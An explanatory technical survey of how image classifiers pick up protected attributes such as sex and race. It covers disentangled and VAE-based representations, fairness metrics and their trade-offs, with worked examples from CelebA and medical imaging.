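# Disentangled representations and protected attributes in image classification: methods, fairness metrics and evidence

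## Why image classifiers pick up protected attributes, and what disentangling means

A disentangled representation is a numerical description of an image that encodes different properties in separate parts, each of which can be removed on its own. Researchers first wanted neural networks to produce such representations because a description that keeps nearly all the information in an image, sorted by property, can serve many tasks. Fairness researchers took up the idea because an image classifier can come to rely on a person's sex, race, age or skin tone when these correlate with the label it predicts. If a network represented these attributes separately from the rest of the image, engineers could discard them, ignore them or vary them during training, and the predictions might treat groups of people more equally.

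Characteristics like these, on which decisions should not wrongly depend, are called protected attributes. According to *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (Parraga, More and colleagues, 2022), deciding which ones to protect is only partly a technical matter. For instance, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity and may then need protection too.

### From pixels to a prediction

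The field's standard example is a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA. *SegDebias* (2025) describes CelebA as a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that paid annotators supplied the labels. One label records whether the hair is blond, and another records whether the person is male. Researchers train a network to predict the first attribute and then examine how it has used the second.

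A neural network that classifies images first passes the pixels through a long series of non-linear transformations to produce a list of numbers, called the representation. Its last layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce a prediction. If X is the photograph, Z the representation and Ŷ the prediction, then Z = g(X) and Ŷ = h(Z), where g is everything up to the last layer and h is the last layer. In DenseNet-121, a network common in medical imaging, Z has 1,024 entries. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) points out that none of these entries has a predefined meaning. Nobody can therefore simply look up the entry for sex and see whether the last layer uses it.

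Ordinary training sets the weights of both stages. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as a search for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where n is the number of training photographs and the loss ℓ grows as the prediction for photograph xᵢ departs from its true label yᵢ. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Nothing in the formula refers to sex, and every photograph counts the same.

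According to *ExMap* (2024), CelebA's training set contains 22,880 blond women, 71,629 other women, 1,387 blond men and 66,874 other men. About 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Labelling every man as not blond would misclassify 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs, less than 1%. Any visible sign of maleness is therefore strong evidence against blond hair, and a classifier trained to lower the average loss will learn to use it.

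Networks also tend to learn whichever cue is easiest to fit, which is called simplicity bias. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays instead of the lungs. The usual test does not reveal this problem, because the test images normally carry the same correlation as the training images.

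Sagawa and colleagues trained a network that classified 94.8% of CelebA's test photographs correctly but only 41.1% of those in its worst group, blond men. Its worst-group accuracy on the training photographs was 99.9%, so it had fitted the blond men it was trained on almost perfectly but did not generalize to new ones. The 41.1% figure should be treated with some caution because the test set contains just 180 blond men, and each of them changes it by more than half a percentage point. The result also varies with the network. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies between 0.20 and 0.84 for ordinary training, across CelebA and a bird dataset with four pretrained networks.

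### Containing, depending and unequal results

Discussions of this problem often conflate three claims: that the representation contains the attribute, that the prediction depends on it, and that groups get unequal results. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a studio photographs equal numbers of blond men, dark-haired men, blond women and dark-haired women, and lights the women more brightly. The representation has two entries, L and F. L is the measured lightness of the hair, which the extra light raises by 2, and F is a facial cue that equals 1 for women and 0 for men.

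| Photograph | L | F | Rule 1: blond if L > 5 | Rule 2: blond if L − 2F > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond man | 6 | 0 | blond | blond |
| Dark-haired man | 4 | 0 | not blond | not blond |
| Blond woman | 8 | 1 | blond | blond |
| Dark-haired woman | 6 | 1 | blond (wrong) | not blond |

The representation contains information about sex, because sex can be inferred from F. Rule 1 does not use F, so editing the face alone would change none of its predictions. Rule 2 does use F, and changing F from 0 to 1 for a blond man flips its prediction. Yet Rule 2 classifies everyone correctly, because it uses sex to correct for the effect of the lighting. Rule 1 produces the unequal results, since it misclassifies every dark-haired woman and classifies every man correctly.

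Deleting F would not remove all information about sex from the representation either. One could still guess a person's sex correctly from L alone three times in four. In CelebA, even the true label carries information about sex, since women appear in 94% of the training photographs that show blond hair but only 58% of training photographs overall. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, make the general point that a representation containing only task-relevant features can still reveal group membership, because those features are more common in one group.

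To test whether a representation contains a protected attribute, researchers usually freeze the representation and measure how well a separate classifier can learn to predict the attribute from it. Glocker and colleagues showed that this decodability is weak evidence that a model depends on the attribute. They used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions, with records of patients' sex, age and self-reported race. Race was about as decodable from a disease detector (an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation) as from a network trained only on everyday photographs (0.77 to 0.79). Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) could predict sex, age group and race to varying degrees from 1.3 million tissue slides in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical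 Histopathology*. They also caution that neither predictability nor a gap in performance demonstrates that a model uses the attribute.

Gaps can also have several causes at once. When Glocker and colleagues resampled their test patients so that racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates, the differences in error rates for the label "no finding" mostly disappeared, but detection of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained poorer in Black patients.

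A classifier's dependence on a protected attribute needs a separate test, and the most direct one is to change the attribute and nothing else. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to alter the sex-related features of CelebA faces. Human annotators removed the poor edits, which left 230 photographs. An ordinary hair-colour classifier changed its prediction on 10.26% of them. On the regular test photographs, the same classifier's error rates for men and women with the same hair colour differed by as much as 47.1 percentage points. The two figures differ so much partly because the editor did not change features such as hair length, which correlate with sex in the photographs but are not part of it.

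Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took a network trained on CelebA in the ordinary way, kept its representation fixed, and fitted a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each combination of sex and hair colour. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The representation therefore already held usable information about blond men's hair, and much of the harm came from how the old last layer weighted it. This weakens the case for rebuilding the representation, though retraining the last layer does require some photographs labelled for sex.

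### Factors of variation, content and style

A factor of variation is a property that differs between images, such as pose, hair colour or skin tone. People choose these properties; *DOT-VAE* (2022) calls a factor "an abstract human defined concept". Disentangling means giving each factor its own place in Z, but *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) finds no widely agreed definition beyond that. Some researchers require each entry of Z to capture at most one factor (modularity). Others require each factor to occupy only one entry (compactness). Removing an attribute requires some form of both. Removing sex, for example, reduces task performance if the deleted part of Z also encodes hair colour, and fails if other parts still encode sex.

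Disentangling also differs from invariance, in which the representation stops responding to a factor. *Representation Learning* (2012), an influential early review, recommended disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical, because a later task may need information that the current one does not. Fairness methods often separate the factors in this way but then discard those that encode the protected attribute.

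A coarser division splits an image into content, which should decide the label, and style, which can change without changing the label. This is roughly the split between task-relevant and task-irrelevant factors in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023). For the hair classifier, content is hair colour, and style includes the background, the pose and, in some proposals, the person's sex. Authors use these terms inconsistently. *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement* (Gabbay and Hoshen, 2019) uses "content" for what remains once the class label is set aside, so head pose counts as content in a face recognition system.

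A nuisance attribute such as background can be treated as style because it is irrelevant to the label by definition, but a protected attribute may be relevant. Skin tone doesn't affect whether someone is smiling, but it does affect how a skin lesion looks. Inflammation that appears red on pale skin can appear brown or purple on dark skin. Parraga and colleagues cite medical diagnosis as a case where ethnicity can legitimately matter. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) trace the signal for age, sex and race in brain scans mainly to anatomy and only secondarily to how the scanner produced the image.

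Still, a plausible biological link does not prove that a given classifier relies on it rather than on a shortcut. Ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, so removing age from a network's features might also remove signs of disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tested this by pairing each patient with a healthy person of similar age and, where numbers allowed, the same sex, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis. Before pairing, erasing age and sex lowered AUC by up to 0.09 on one small glaucoma dataset. After pairing, it lowered AUC by no more than 0.005, the smallest drop the test could detect, in any of six pretrained models for eye photographs and chest X-rays. In these data, at least, the models had been using age and sex mostly as shortcuts.

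### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

Many disentangling methods build on the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, the latent code. The decoder produces a reconstruction x̂ from z alone. Training minimises the difference between x and x̂, for example the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Since z is far shorter than the image, it can hold only what matters most to the reconstruction. This bottleneck often extracts the main factors of variation but does not necessarily separate them, as *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018) notes. For example, one entry of z may rise both when a face turns and when its hair gets lighter.

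The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and a penalty. For each image the encoder now outputs a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ for every entry j of the code, and the entry itself is a random draw, zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard normal noise. Training minimises

L(x) = −E[log p(x | z)] + β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first part is the reconstruction term. It is small when the decoder, given codes drawn for this image, assigns the original image a high probability. The second part is the penalty term. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, to compare q(z | x), the distribution of codes for this image, with a fixed reference p(z), usually a standard normal distribution with independent entries. In that case

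KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

which equals zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, that is, when the code carries no information about the image at all. Every bit of information in the code therefore has a price. The original VAE sets β to 1. Its best-known descendant, the β-VAE, sets β higher, accepting blurrier reconstructions in the hope that each entry will settle on one independent factor.

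Researchers often test that hope on dSprites, a synthetic set of 737,280 small black-and-white images showing a square, an ellipse or a heart in every combination of 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 1,024 positions. The factors behind each image are known exactly, so researchers can check whether each entry of the code follows just one of them. Photographs of people don't allow this check. Their factors are also correlated, whereas the entries of the code are independent in the VAE's reference distribution.

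The penalty can also fail in practice. Gabbay and Hoshen wanted a code free of class information, but found that under a KL penalty nearly all entries carried no information, while a few had large means and tiny spreads. Class information leaked through those few. They replaced the learned spread with noise of a fixed size.

### Four views and what divides them

Researchers disagree about what disentanglement can do for fairness. The most hopeful view is that unsupervised disentanglement, which needs no labels for the protected attribute, makes predictions fairer by itself, because once the factors are separated, a classifier can use hair colour without also using sex. Researchers who trust the unsupervised method less use labels to confine the protected attribute to one part of the representation, then discard that part. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A survey of recent methods for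 addressing AI fairness and bias*, describe this approach as splitting the representation into protected and target attributes and using only the target. A third group treats the protected attribute as style and trains the classifier to give the same answer however that style varies.

Parikh and colleagues argue that removing demographic information is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness, and that it can create new bias where groups differ in how often the label is positive. Not all the evidence supports them. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased sex, race and age from chest X-ray features as far as a linear method could, and age-related gaps in underdiagnosis shrank.

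These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether a model can separate sex or skin tone from the other information in a photograph. The prevailing view is that this is impossible without labels or further assumptions, but *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) disputes it. The second is whether a classifier that ignores the attribute will make errors at equal rates across groups, which Rule 1 in the invented studio did not. The third is whether the reported gains survive a fair comparison with ordinary training, including simple fixes such as a new last layer, and whether they hold on images from a hospital or camera that the designers had no data from.

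## Fairness metrics and what each requires of a representation

Treating groups equally can mean making positive predictions at equal rates, making errors at equal rates, or giving scores that mean the same thing in every group. A classifier that achieves one of these often cannot achieve another. The choice of metric determines which properties a representation needs and whether removing the protected attribute from it helps.

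### Metrics that compare groups

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive prediction. For a classifier that predicts blond hair, parity means labelling the same share of men and women blond, regardless of how many in each group are blond. In CelebA's training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier that got every photograph right would have a gap of 22 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to demographic parity because it rules out a perfect classifier in cases like this. They added that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance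 rates matched.

Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who have the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1 the two sides are true-positive rates, such as the share of blond people whom the classifier labels blond, and for y = 0 they are false-positive rates. Equal opportunity is a looser version that requires only equal true-positive rates, and a perfect classifier satisfies both criteria. Equal opportunity suits tasks where most of the harm comes from missing positive cases.

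Calibration by group concerns the score S, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes before a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. It requires

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

for every score s and every group a. Among patients with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% of the men and 70% of the women should have the disease. Otherwise a doctor would have a reason to read the same score differently for men and women. A slightly weaker condition, which *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) calls sufficiency, requires only that a given score go with the same probability in every group, whatever that probability is. For yes-or-no predictions, this means that a positive prediction is correct equally often in each group, and so is a negative one.

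Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, min P(Ŷ = Y | group), so it measures a level rather than a difference between groups. Its value depends heavily on how researchers define the groups. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) divides people by protected attribute alone, whereas Sagawa and colleagues divided them by attribute and true label together. A classifier that labels everyone in CelebA's training set "not blond" is correct for about 98% of the men and 76% of the women. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 76% under the first definition but zero under the second, because it misclassifies every blond person.

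When images are grouped by both hair color and sex, high worst-group accuracy also limits the equalized-odds gap. The accuracies of the four groups are then the true-positive rates for men and women and one minus their false-positive rates. If the lowest of the four is 90%, neither rate can differ between men and women by more than 10 points. A small equalized-odds gap does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy, however, since a classifier that never predicts "blond" has no gap but misclassifies every blond person.

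### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply fairness to one person at a time. They call a prediction fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every alternative group a′. Here Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction that would have resulted from setting the attribute to a′. Working it out takes three steps. One infers the person's background factors from the actual data, sets the attribute to its new value, and then recomputes everything that the attribute influences, including the prediction. The definition therefore needs a causal model, an account of what the attribute influences and how.

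In the invented studio, which lit women more brightly, whether a rule is counterfactually fair depends entirely on the assumed causal model. Rule 1 used only the measured lightness of the hair, and Rule 2 subtracted 2 for women to correct for the lighting. If a change of sex alters only the face, Rule 1 is counterfactually fair and Rule 2 is not. But if the studio would also have lit the same person more brightly as a woman, the measured lightness of a dark-haired man would rise from 4 to 6. Rule 1 would then switch to "blond", while Rule 2 would keep its prediction. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance, in which members of one racial group drive red cars more often but have no more accidents, and aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red. Prices based on colour alone overcharge that group, and a linear model that also uses race can correct the error.

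A prediction is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that the protected attribute doesn't influence. Few factors in images of people obviously meet this condition. Parikh and colleagues note that changing a demographic attribute in a medical image may also change anatomy, physiology, overlapping diseases and how a disease appears. Researchers who work with photographs usually measure counterfactual disparity instead, which is how often editing only the protected attribute in an image changes the prediction. Jung and colleagues measured a disparity of 10.26% on edited CelebA faces.

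### From invariance to fairness metrics

Methods that remove a protected attribute A from a representation Z usually aim for one of two conditions. Marginal invariance, written Z ⊥ A, means that Z has the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance, written Z ⊥ A | Y, means that Z has the same distribution in every group among cases with the same true label Y. Parikh and colleagues explain that each condition guarantees one of the group metrics, provided that the last layer h and its threshold do not use A separately.

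Under marginal invariance, p(z | a) = p(z). The rate of positive predictions in group a is the total probability of the representations that h classifies as positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ p(z | a) = Σ p(z), summing over every z with h(z) = 1

The last sum does not depend on a, so every group has the same positive rate, which is demographic parity. Now restrict everything to cases with true label y. Class-conditional invariance means p(z | y, a) = p(z | y), so

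P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Σ p(z | y, a) = Σ p(z | y), over the same z

This is again the same for every a, which gives equalized odds. For continuous representations, integrals replace the sums.

Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because a metric is computed from one classifier's predictions, whereas invariance constrains every classifier that could be built on the representation. The studio's representation had neither kind of invariance, since it contained a facial cue that revealed sex perfectly. Rule 2 still satisfied both demographic parity and equalized odds, because it labelled half the men and half the women blond and made no mistakes. Rule 1 used the same representation and violated both metrics.

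That stronger guarantee is useful when someone else will train the last layer. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) shows that it can also hold approximately. Any rule that computes Ŷ from Z can also be used to guess group membership, by guessing group 1 whenever Ŷ = 1. If the best possible guesser has a balanced accuracy of b (the average of its accuracies in the two groups), the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on Z is at most 2b − 1. For example, if b is 55%, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. However, researchers can test only the guessers they train, and a weak one makes the representation look safer than it is.

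The two kinds of invariance also react differently when the base rate π, the share of a group whose true label is positive, changes. The distribution of Z in group a is a mixture:

p(z | a) = πₐ p(z | Y = 1, a) + (1 − πₐ) p(z | Y = 0, a)

Suppose a disease becomes more common among women but looks the same as before in those who have it. Only the mixture weights πₐ and 1 − πₐ change. Class-conditional invariance still holds because it depends only on the two distributions being mixed, but marginal invariance generally fails because it also depends on the weights. A representation with marginal invariance at one hospital can therefore lack it at another where the patients differ only in how common the disease is.

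### What demographic parity costs when base rates differ

Suppose that group 1 has 40 positives among 100 people and group 2 has 20 among 100. A perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 20 points and no equalized-odds gap. Now force it to make the same number of positive predictions in each group, choosing as accurately as possible:

| Positive predictions (group 1 / group 2) | True-positive rates | False-positive rates | Error rates |
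|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 20 (perfect) | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 20 / 20 | 50% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% |
| 30 / 30 | 75% / 100% | 0% / 12.5% | 10% / 10% |
| 40 / 40 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 25% | 0% / 20% |

With 30 positive predictions each, the classifier misses 10 of the 40 positives in group 1 and wrongly selects 10 of the 80 negatives in group 2. In all three rows with parity, the two error rates sum to 20%, and no classifier that satisfies parity can do better. Let A = 0 in group 1 and A = 1 in group 2, and write e for a group's error rate and r for the shared rate of positive predictions. A classifier that selects 30 people from a group with 40 positives must make at least 10 errors, so in general eₐ ≥ |r − πₐ|. Adding the two groups gives

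e₀ + e₁ ≥ |r − π₀| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* and extended it to approximate parity, where the minimum summed error falls by the size of the remaining parity gap. When they trained a network on census records to hide sex, reducing the parity gap from 18.9 to 2.8 points raised the summed error from 27.5% to 36.0%.

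One group must bear at least half the minimum, and the bound allows it to bear all of it, as the rows for 20 and 40 predictions show. If that group is small, its errors may barely lower overall accuracy, as happened with CelebA's blond men.

The row with 30 predictions satisfies another metric, accuracy parity, because both groups have an error rate of 10%. But group 1's errors are all missed cases, while group 2's are all false alarms. Zhao and Gordon also proved that the difference in error rates is at most the sum of three terms: the label noise in the two groups, the distance between the groups' representations, and how often the best rules for the two groups disagree. Marginal invariance removes the second term, which is a good argument for it when base rates are similar. When they differ, the remaining terms add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|, because the same representations must then go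 with positive labels more often in one group. The theorem therefore cannot rule out a 20-point difference in error rates in the example, and this difference occurs in two rows of the table.

### When the true label is in doubt

Suppose now that the labels are wrong: group 2 also has 40 sick people, but doctors diagnosed only 20 of them. A classifier that reproduces the records exactly still has no equalized-odds gap, perfect worst-group accuracy and perfect calibration in each group, because these metrics all use the recorded label. Yet it finds every sick person in group 1 and only half of those in group 2. Only demographic parity shows a gap, and the same 20-point gap was harmless when the labels were correct.

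Kusner and colleagues describe the same problem in crime prediction, where an arrest record partly measures how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. Enforcing equal opportunity on such labels does not undo the unfairness that produced them.

For image tasks with trustworthy labels, such as visible hair colour or a tumour confirmed by biopsy, equalized odds and worst-group accuracy are therefore the natural choices. Equal opportunity is enough if missed cases are the main concern, and calibration by group matters if people will act on the score itself. Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness make more sense when the label records a questionable judgement, such as CelebA's label for whether a face is attractive, because neither definition refers to Y. But neither corrects the label. Demographic parity cannot identify the 20 undiagnosed people in group 2, and it wrongly signals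 unfairness when the groups really do differ. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness (2023), suggests that if people cannot agree on an adequate target, the right response may be not to train a classifier.

### Which metrics conflict

When base rates differ, demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration by group conflict in pairs, under slightly different conditions.

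Demographic parity and calibration cannot both hold for the same score if the label depends on the group. Calibrated scores average to each group's base rate, which in the example is 0.4 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2. Parity of scores requires the same distribution, and so the same average, in both groups. Marginal invariance therefore rules out calibration by group whenever base rates differ.

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when the label has two values, base rates differ and the predictions carry some information about the label. A group's rate of positive predictions is

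P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = TPR · πₐ + FPR · (1 − πₐ)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, the result can be equal only when TPR = FPR, which means that the classifier selects positives and negatives equally often. With three or more possible labels, as Barocas and colleagues point out, the two metrics can sometimes hold together. Demographic parity is also compatible with equal opportunity alone, as the row with 40 predictions in each group shows.

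The conflict between equalized odds and calibration became famous through COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk far more often than white defendants, and its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be true, using an identity that holds within any group:

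FPR = π/(1 − π) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct. If PPV is 80% and TPR is 75% in both groups of the example, the false-positive rate must be 12.5% in group 1 and about 4.7% in group 2. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so matching predictive values made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable.

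For yes-or-no predictions, this conflict arises whenever base rates differ and the classifier makes some false-positive errors. For scores, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can be calibrated by group and have equal averages across groups, both among positives and among negatives, only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

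These results apply when both metrics describe the same output. A calibrated score can sometimes produce equal error rates when thresholded into decisions. Class-conditional invariance is stricter than equal error rates because it equalises the whole distribution of scores across groups within each class. Requiring it when only the decisions need equal error rates can therefore sacrifice calibration unnecessarily.

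Calibration by group may depend on the information that fair representation learning tries to remove. According to Barocas and colleagues, ordinary training often produces approximate calibration by group, but only if the classifier can detect group membership. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* requires sufficiency and looks for the classifier that deviates least from equalized odds. The resulting classifiers often perform almost as well as the most accurate ones that satisfy sufficiency.

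### One name for several equalized-odds gaps

Equalized odds compares true-positive rates and false-positive rates between groups, and papers combine the two differences in several ways. With 30 positive predictions in each group, the true-positive rates in the example differ by 25 points and the false-positive rates by 12.5. The equalized-odds gap is 25 points as a maximum, 18.75 as a mean and 37.5 as a sum. Zietlow and colleagues use the sum, and *FairBalance* (2021) uses the mean. The 47.1-point gap that Jung and colleagues measured for hair colour is a maximum.

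Numbers from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same dataset. A signed average of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates can also be zero because the two differences cancel. *FairBalance* therefore treats equalized odds as fully achieved only when both this average and the difference in true-positive rates are zero.

### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. Suppose a screening system finds 90 of 100 cancers in group 1 and 70 of 100 in group 2. After retraining, it finds 70 in each. The equal-opportunity gap has fallen from 20 points to zero, but the system misses 20 more cancers in group 1 and finds no more in group 2. A system that found 65 in each group would also have a gap of zero, but it would miss more cancers in both groups than the original system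 did.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object mainly to losses that help nobody. If finding 80 cancers in group 1 instead of 90 were the only way to find 80 in group 2, the loss would at least benefit group 2.

Zietlow and colleagues explain why fairness penalties are especially prone to making image classifiers less accurate for every group. Large networks fit their training photographs almost perfectly, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did even for blond men. The gap between groups that matters appears only on new photographs, so a penalty on the training gap has almost nothing to correct. The penalty can still narrow the gap on new photographs by making predictions worse overall, since a constant or random classifier satisfies equalized odds perfectly. In Zietlow and colleagues' CelebA experiments, stronger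 penalties narrowed the gap, but accuracy fell even in the worst-off group.

They recommend reporting worst-group accuracy, which improves only if the worst-off group does better. The lowest true-positive rate would be a poor substitute, because a classifier that always predicts "positive" scores 100% on it. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group. If the screening system had to find at least 85% of cancers in each group, it would have to improve for group 2 but would not need to get worse for group 1. Lowering the threshold for group 2 might be enough to reach the minimum, but it would also cause more false alarms in that group.

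## The view that unsupervised disentanglement makes predictions fairer

Measuring a gap in predictions between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, and so, usually, does closing it. Many image collections lack this information, sometimes for privacy reasons. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) asked whether disentangling could help when group labels are missing. If a network trained only on unlabelled images gave each factor of variation its own entry in the representation, a classifier trained later to predict hair colour could use the entry for hair colour and ignore the one for sex. Nobody would have to label sex, or even know in advance that it needed protection, and the same representation could serve other tasks with other protected attributes.

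### A hidden attribute that is independent of the label

Locatello and colleagues assume that independent factors of variation produce each image through an unknown mixing process. One factor is the target Y and another is the protected attribute A. An encoder first learns from images alone, and a classifier then learns to predict Y from the encoder's codes. Neither stage uses A.

Since Y and A are independent, every group has the same base rate. A classifier that makes no mistakes therefore satisfies demographic parity, which it would not do if base rates differed.

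The invented studio fits these assumptions. Sex and hair colour were independent, but the brighter light on women made the measured lightness L depend on both. A reading of 6 could come only from a blond man or a dark-haired woman, so among photographs with that reading, sex determined hair colour. Half the men and half the women were blond, but Rule 1, which used L alone, labelled half the men and all the women blond, a demographic parity gap of 50 percentage points.

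A disentangled code for the same photographs would store the hair's own lightness, D = L − 2F, in one entry and the facial cue F in the other. A classifier could then apply a threshold to D and ignore F. More generally, let Z_Y be a part of the representation that depends only on Y, and Z_A a part that depends only on A. Because Y and A are independent,

P(Y | Z_Y, Z_A) = P(Y | Z_Y)

Using Z_A does not improve the prediction, so the best classifier does not need it. Predictions based on Z_Y alone satisfy demographic parity because Z_Y has the same distribution in every group.

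A classifier could also learn the correction from L and F, as Rule 2 did. But in real images the mixing may be too complicated for a classifier to undo, and Locatello and colleagues note that its training may not reward separating the factors.

### A perfect classifier that violates demographic parity

In the studio, a classifier could avoid unfairness by making no mistakes, but not all images allow this. Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues states that when an image entangles Y and A, even a perfect classifier can violate demographic parity. "Perfect" here means that the classifier predicts each label with the correct probability given the image, P(Ŷ | X) = P(Y | X), so it can still get the label wrong.

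The proof of the theorem uses a counterexample in which X = min(Y, A). For example, suppose that everyone in one group wears a hat that covers their hair, and nobody in the other group wears a hat. Let A = 1 for people without hats, Y = 1 for blond people, and X = 1 if blond hair is visible.

| Person | Y | A | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, no hat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark-haired, no hat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
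| Blond, hat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark-haired, hat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four kinds of people are equally common, one third of those with X = 0 are blond. The perfect classifier therefore predicts "blond" with probability 1 when X = 1 and with probability 1/3 when X = 0. Its rates of positive predictions are

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓ = ⅔

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = ⅓

Half of the people with hats and half of those without are blond, yet the classifier labels people without hats blond twice as often. If b is the share of people who are blond and q is the share without hats, the difference between the two groups' rates of being labeled blond is b(1 − b)/(1 − qb), which is above zero unless everyone or no one is blond.

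This counterexample does not show that disentanglement would help, because the hat removes the information needed for a fair and accurate prediction. A classifier that sees only X can satisfy demographic parity here only by ignoring the image and treating X = 0 and X = 1 alike. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that disentanglement may not help in such cases. The theorem shows that independence and an optimal classifier do not guarantee parity. Evidence that disentanglement helps has to come from experiments on images whose factors a network can recover, as it could in the studio.

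### Penalties that encourage separate factors

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods, all of them variational autoencoders with a modified training objective. Most of the differences between them concern how they treat the VAE's penalty term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the code for an image and a fixed reference distribution p(z). Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, set out a decomposition of this penalty, averaged over all images:

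average KL = I(X; Z) + KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes across the whole dataset. The first term is the mutual information between image and code, or how much the code reveals about the image. The second, called total correlation, is zero only when the entries of the code are independent. The third measures how far each entry's distribution is from its reference distribution.

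The β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β. This encourages independent entries but also penalises information about the image, so its reconstructions get blurrier. AnnealedVAE also limits the information in the code, but gradually relaxes the limit during training.

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE put extra weight on total correlation alone. In the studio, the code (L, F) has a total correlation of half a bit, because L tends to be higher for women. The disentangled code (D, F) has a total correlation of zero, so this penalty favours it. FactorVAE estimates total correlation by training a second network to distinguish real codes from codes whose entries come from different images. β-TCVAE estimates it directly from each batch of training images.

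The remaining two methods, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, penalise covariance between entries and push each entry's variance towards 1. DIP-VAE-I does this for the encoder's means and DIP-VAE-II for the sampled codes. Covariance captures only linear relationships, so entries can have zero covariance and still depend on each other.

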